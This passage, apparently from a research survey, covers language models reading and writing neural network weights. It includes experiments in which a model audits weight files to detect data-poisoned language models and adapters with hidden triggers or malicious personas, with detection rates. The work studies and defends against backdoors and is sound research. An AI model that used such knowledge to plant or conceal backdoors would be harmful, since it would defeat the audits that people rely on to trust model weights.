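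The effect was smaller for readers that other researchers had released. Cha and colleagues tested one of them, HiddenProbe, on 10,000 fields that encode CIFAR-10 photographs. These fields use sine functions, so adding a whole period to a neuron's bias leaves the picture unchanged. Shifts of one period changed 7.3% of HiddenProbe's predictions but barely changed its accuracy, because some wrong predictions became right. Shifts of three periods changed 22.0% of the predictions and lowered accuracy from 57.8% to 54.4%. A reader that used only the fields' outputs made the same predictions after every shift.

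Reading a field's output at 81 points also beat every method in the table that read its weights directly. When people can run a network, observing its behavior may be a stronger baseline than reading its weights. Methods that read weights are most useful when running the network is expensive or risky, or when the question is about how the network was trained.

### Language models that read weights

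All these predictors need a collection of labeled networks. In *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, Takehi, Teoh and colleagues (2026) reported that a general-purpose language model could read a network without such a collection. They gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra the raw weights of four small game-playing networks, each with about 17,000 weights. Astra had no tools and could not run the networks, but it named the right game for all four. The researchers called reading and writing weights in this way weight-space programming.

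The networks' inputs made the task easier than it sounds. Each network received a 10 × 10 grid for each kind of object, such as the player's piece or obstacles, and the prompt said which grid was which. *LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights* (Goedecke, 2026) turned the first layer into heatmaps with a few lines of code. In the heatmap for Breakout, the paddle is a line along the bottom row. Weights for grid cells that an object never enters receive no gradient and stay small, so the large weights show where each kind of object appeared.

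Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026) at the Alan Turing Institute then repeated and extended the experiments. *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* reports that Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 each named the game in all 12 attempts. Both did no better than chance when the researchers shuffled the weights within each matrix, so the models did use the weights.

Goworek and colleagues also trained networks on three games of their own. In one, the player hits moles that pop up in nine holes, using the action that normally does nothing. Astra identified it as Whac-A-Mole in all three attempts and found the holes, but wrongly concluded that the player collects moles by stepping on them. An earlier network had learned to use only six of the holes, and Astra found those six. In another game, an asteroid falls past bullets toward a spaceship. Astra described the layout almost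 perfectly, but it called the game Frogger every time and missed that the ship fires the bullets. Overall, Astra reliably recovered where things were, but usually not what the actions did.

Ahmed (2026), in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, asked whether an LLM's readings of network weights reflect reasoning or memorized knowledge of public datasets. He gave Claude Opus 5.5 the weights of image classifiers, about 125,000 per network, but no tools or class names. The model identified CIFAR-10 classifiers with at least 90% confidence. In the standard CIFAR-10 class order, outputs 0, 1, 8 and 9 are vehicles and the rest are animals, and the signs of the output weights separate the two groups.

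Ahmed then moved the vehicles to outputs 2, 4, 5 and 7. The model found the groups at their new positions but named the classes by the standard order, so its interpretations of all nine class pairs were wrong. It described the outputs for automobiles and trucks as deer and horses. Given a satellite-image classifier with 99.57% accuracy, it identified the images as animals and labeled the output for trees "frog". It also misidentified classifiers of fast-food photographs as CIFAR-10 classifiers.

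The model based some of its readings on sound calculations. The networks' normalization layers keep running averages, and each training step retains 90% of the old value. After three steps, a starting value of 1 contributes only 0.9³, or about 0.73, to the average. From this, the model correctly inferred that one network had stopped training after about three steps. Ahmed concludes that the model combined local arithmetic with knowledge of familiar datasets, and found no evidence that it traced signals through the middle layers. However, most conditions were run only once, and tracing 125,000 weights by hand in a single reply may be infeasible for any reader.

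Network size limits Astra too. *Weight-space programming for tractor guidance controller* (2026) cites a study by Liu and Yang in which Astra, without tools, read networks of 353 weights reliably and did worse at 3,457. Models can read more with tools. *WeightBench* (Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi, 2026) set ten reading tasks in which models could run calculations on the weights but not run the network. The tasks included finding the attention heads that copy earlier text and working out what a round of fine-tuning had taught. GPT-6.1-sol averaged 0.93 out of 1 and Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 0.74, with one or two attempts per task.

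Larger language models are harder to audit. Takehi and colleagues asked Astra which of two language models was sycophantic. According to Maier's *Weight-Space Programming* (2026), Astra failed all four attempts using only the weights. When it could see the models' attention patterns on texts it chose, it was right for all three pairs, which would happen by chance one time in eight.

Goworek and colleagues gave Astra pairs of language models with 190 million weights. One model in each pair had learned to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. Astra could read the files but not run any code.

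| What Astra had to identify | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Model poisoned throughout training | 10 of 10 |
| Model poisoned by later fine-tuning | 7 of 10 |
| Adapter with a malicious persona | 23 of 32 |
| Adapter with a hidden trigger | 13 of 32 and 17 of 32 |

The adapters in the last two rows belong to a different model with 800 million weights, and the last row gives results for two levels of reasoning effort. Random guessing would get at least 7 of 10 right about 17% of the time, and at least 23 of 32 about 1% of the time. In the first row, Astra noticed that some rarely used tokens had trained weights in one model and untouched weights in the other. The gibberish had included those tokens. Astra never identified the trigger or described the harmful behavior.

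### Working weights that training would not produce

Astra's ability to write networks is also relevant to weight generators, because it shows that good weights can be produced without learning p(w). Takehi and colleagues asked Astra for a network that plays Breakout, and it wrote all 20,486 weights in one reply. The network scored 517 points, compared with 25 for one they trained by reinforcement learning, though better-tuned training can probably score far higher.

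Astra's network has only 815 nonzero weights, some as large as 1,000. In a network trained on the game, nearly all weights are nonzero, and their median size is 0.08. Goworek and colleagues had two language models translate Astra's network into ordinary code without running it. Both programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 positions tested. Astra had evidently designed a short program that predicts where the ball will land and moves the paddle there, and encoded it as weights.

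Such a network would count as new and accurate by the standards researchers apply to weight generators, but ordinary training would almost certainly never produce it. The approach works less well when there is no short program to encode. Astra's classifiers for handwritten digits averaged 49.6% accuracy, compared with 82.0% for comparing each image with the average image of each digit and 96.7% for ordinary training of the same network.

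Takehi and colleagues also had Astra raise the math score of the small language model Qwen3.5-0.8B from 7.9% to 48.1% by changing 0.016% of its weights. Astra could use Python and run the model 50 times, so it did not rely on reading weights alone. The edit mostly stopped the model from repeating itself until it ran out of space. *A closer look at “Sparks of Weight-Space Programming”* (Wang, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) shows that the edit is equivalent to a form of activation steering, an existing technique that pushes a model's internal signals in a chosen direction.

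### Whether a density has beaten a predictor

The closest thing to a test of Bayes' rule on weights is the experiment in which Biggs and colleagues used their flow model to identify the training mixtures of held-out language models. A flow model gives a density because its velocity field v stretches or squeezes space as it carries noise to data:

d/dt log p(w_t) = −Σ_i ∂v_i/∂w_i

For example, if the field doubles the distance between neighboring points along a line, the density there halves. The sum has one term per coordinate, so computing it takes little compute for the 50-number codes of Biggs and colleagues but a lot for millions of weights.

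They did not fit a direct predictor to the same codes. The main comparisons for W2T and displacement probing include only direct predictors. So none of these studies shows whether a density or a direct predictor is better at reading a property from weights.

Detecting unusual models is a more natural use for a density, but density doesn't reliably show whether something is wrong with a network. If networks vary independently in 100 directions, each with a standard normal distribution, the density at the average network is about e⁵⁰ times as high as at a typical one. The average of independently trained networks is probably useless, yet it would have the highest density. Rescaling ReLU neurons leaves the function unchanged but can move the weights to a region of very low density, so a harmless change would look suspicious.

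The poisoned language models would make a good test of whether a density fitted to clean models can detect a poisoned one without any examples of poisoning. Fitting the density would take many clean models of the same kind, whereas Astra needed only the two models it was comparing.
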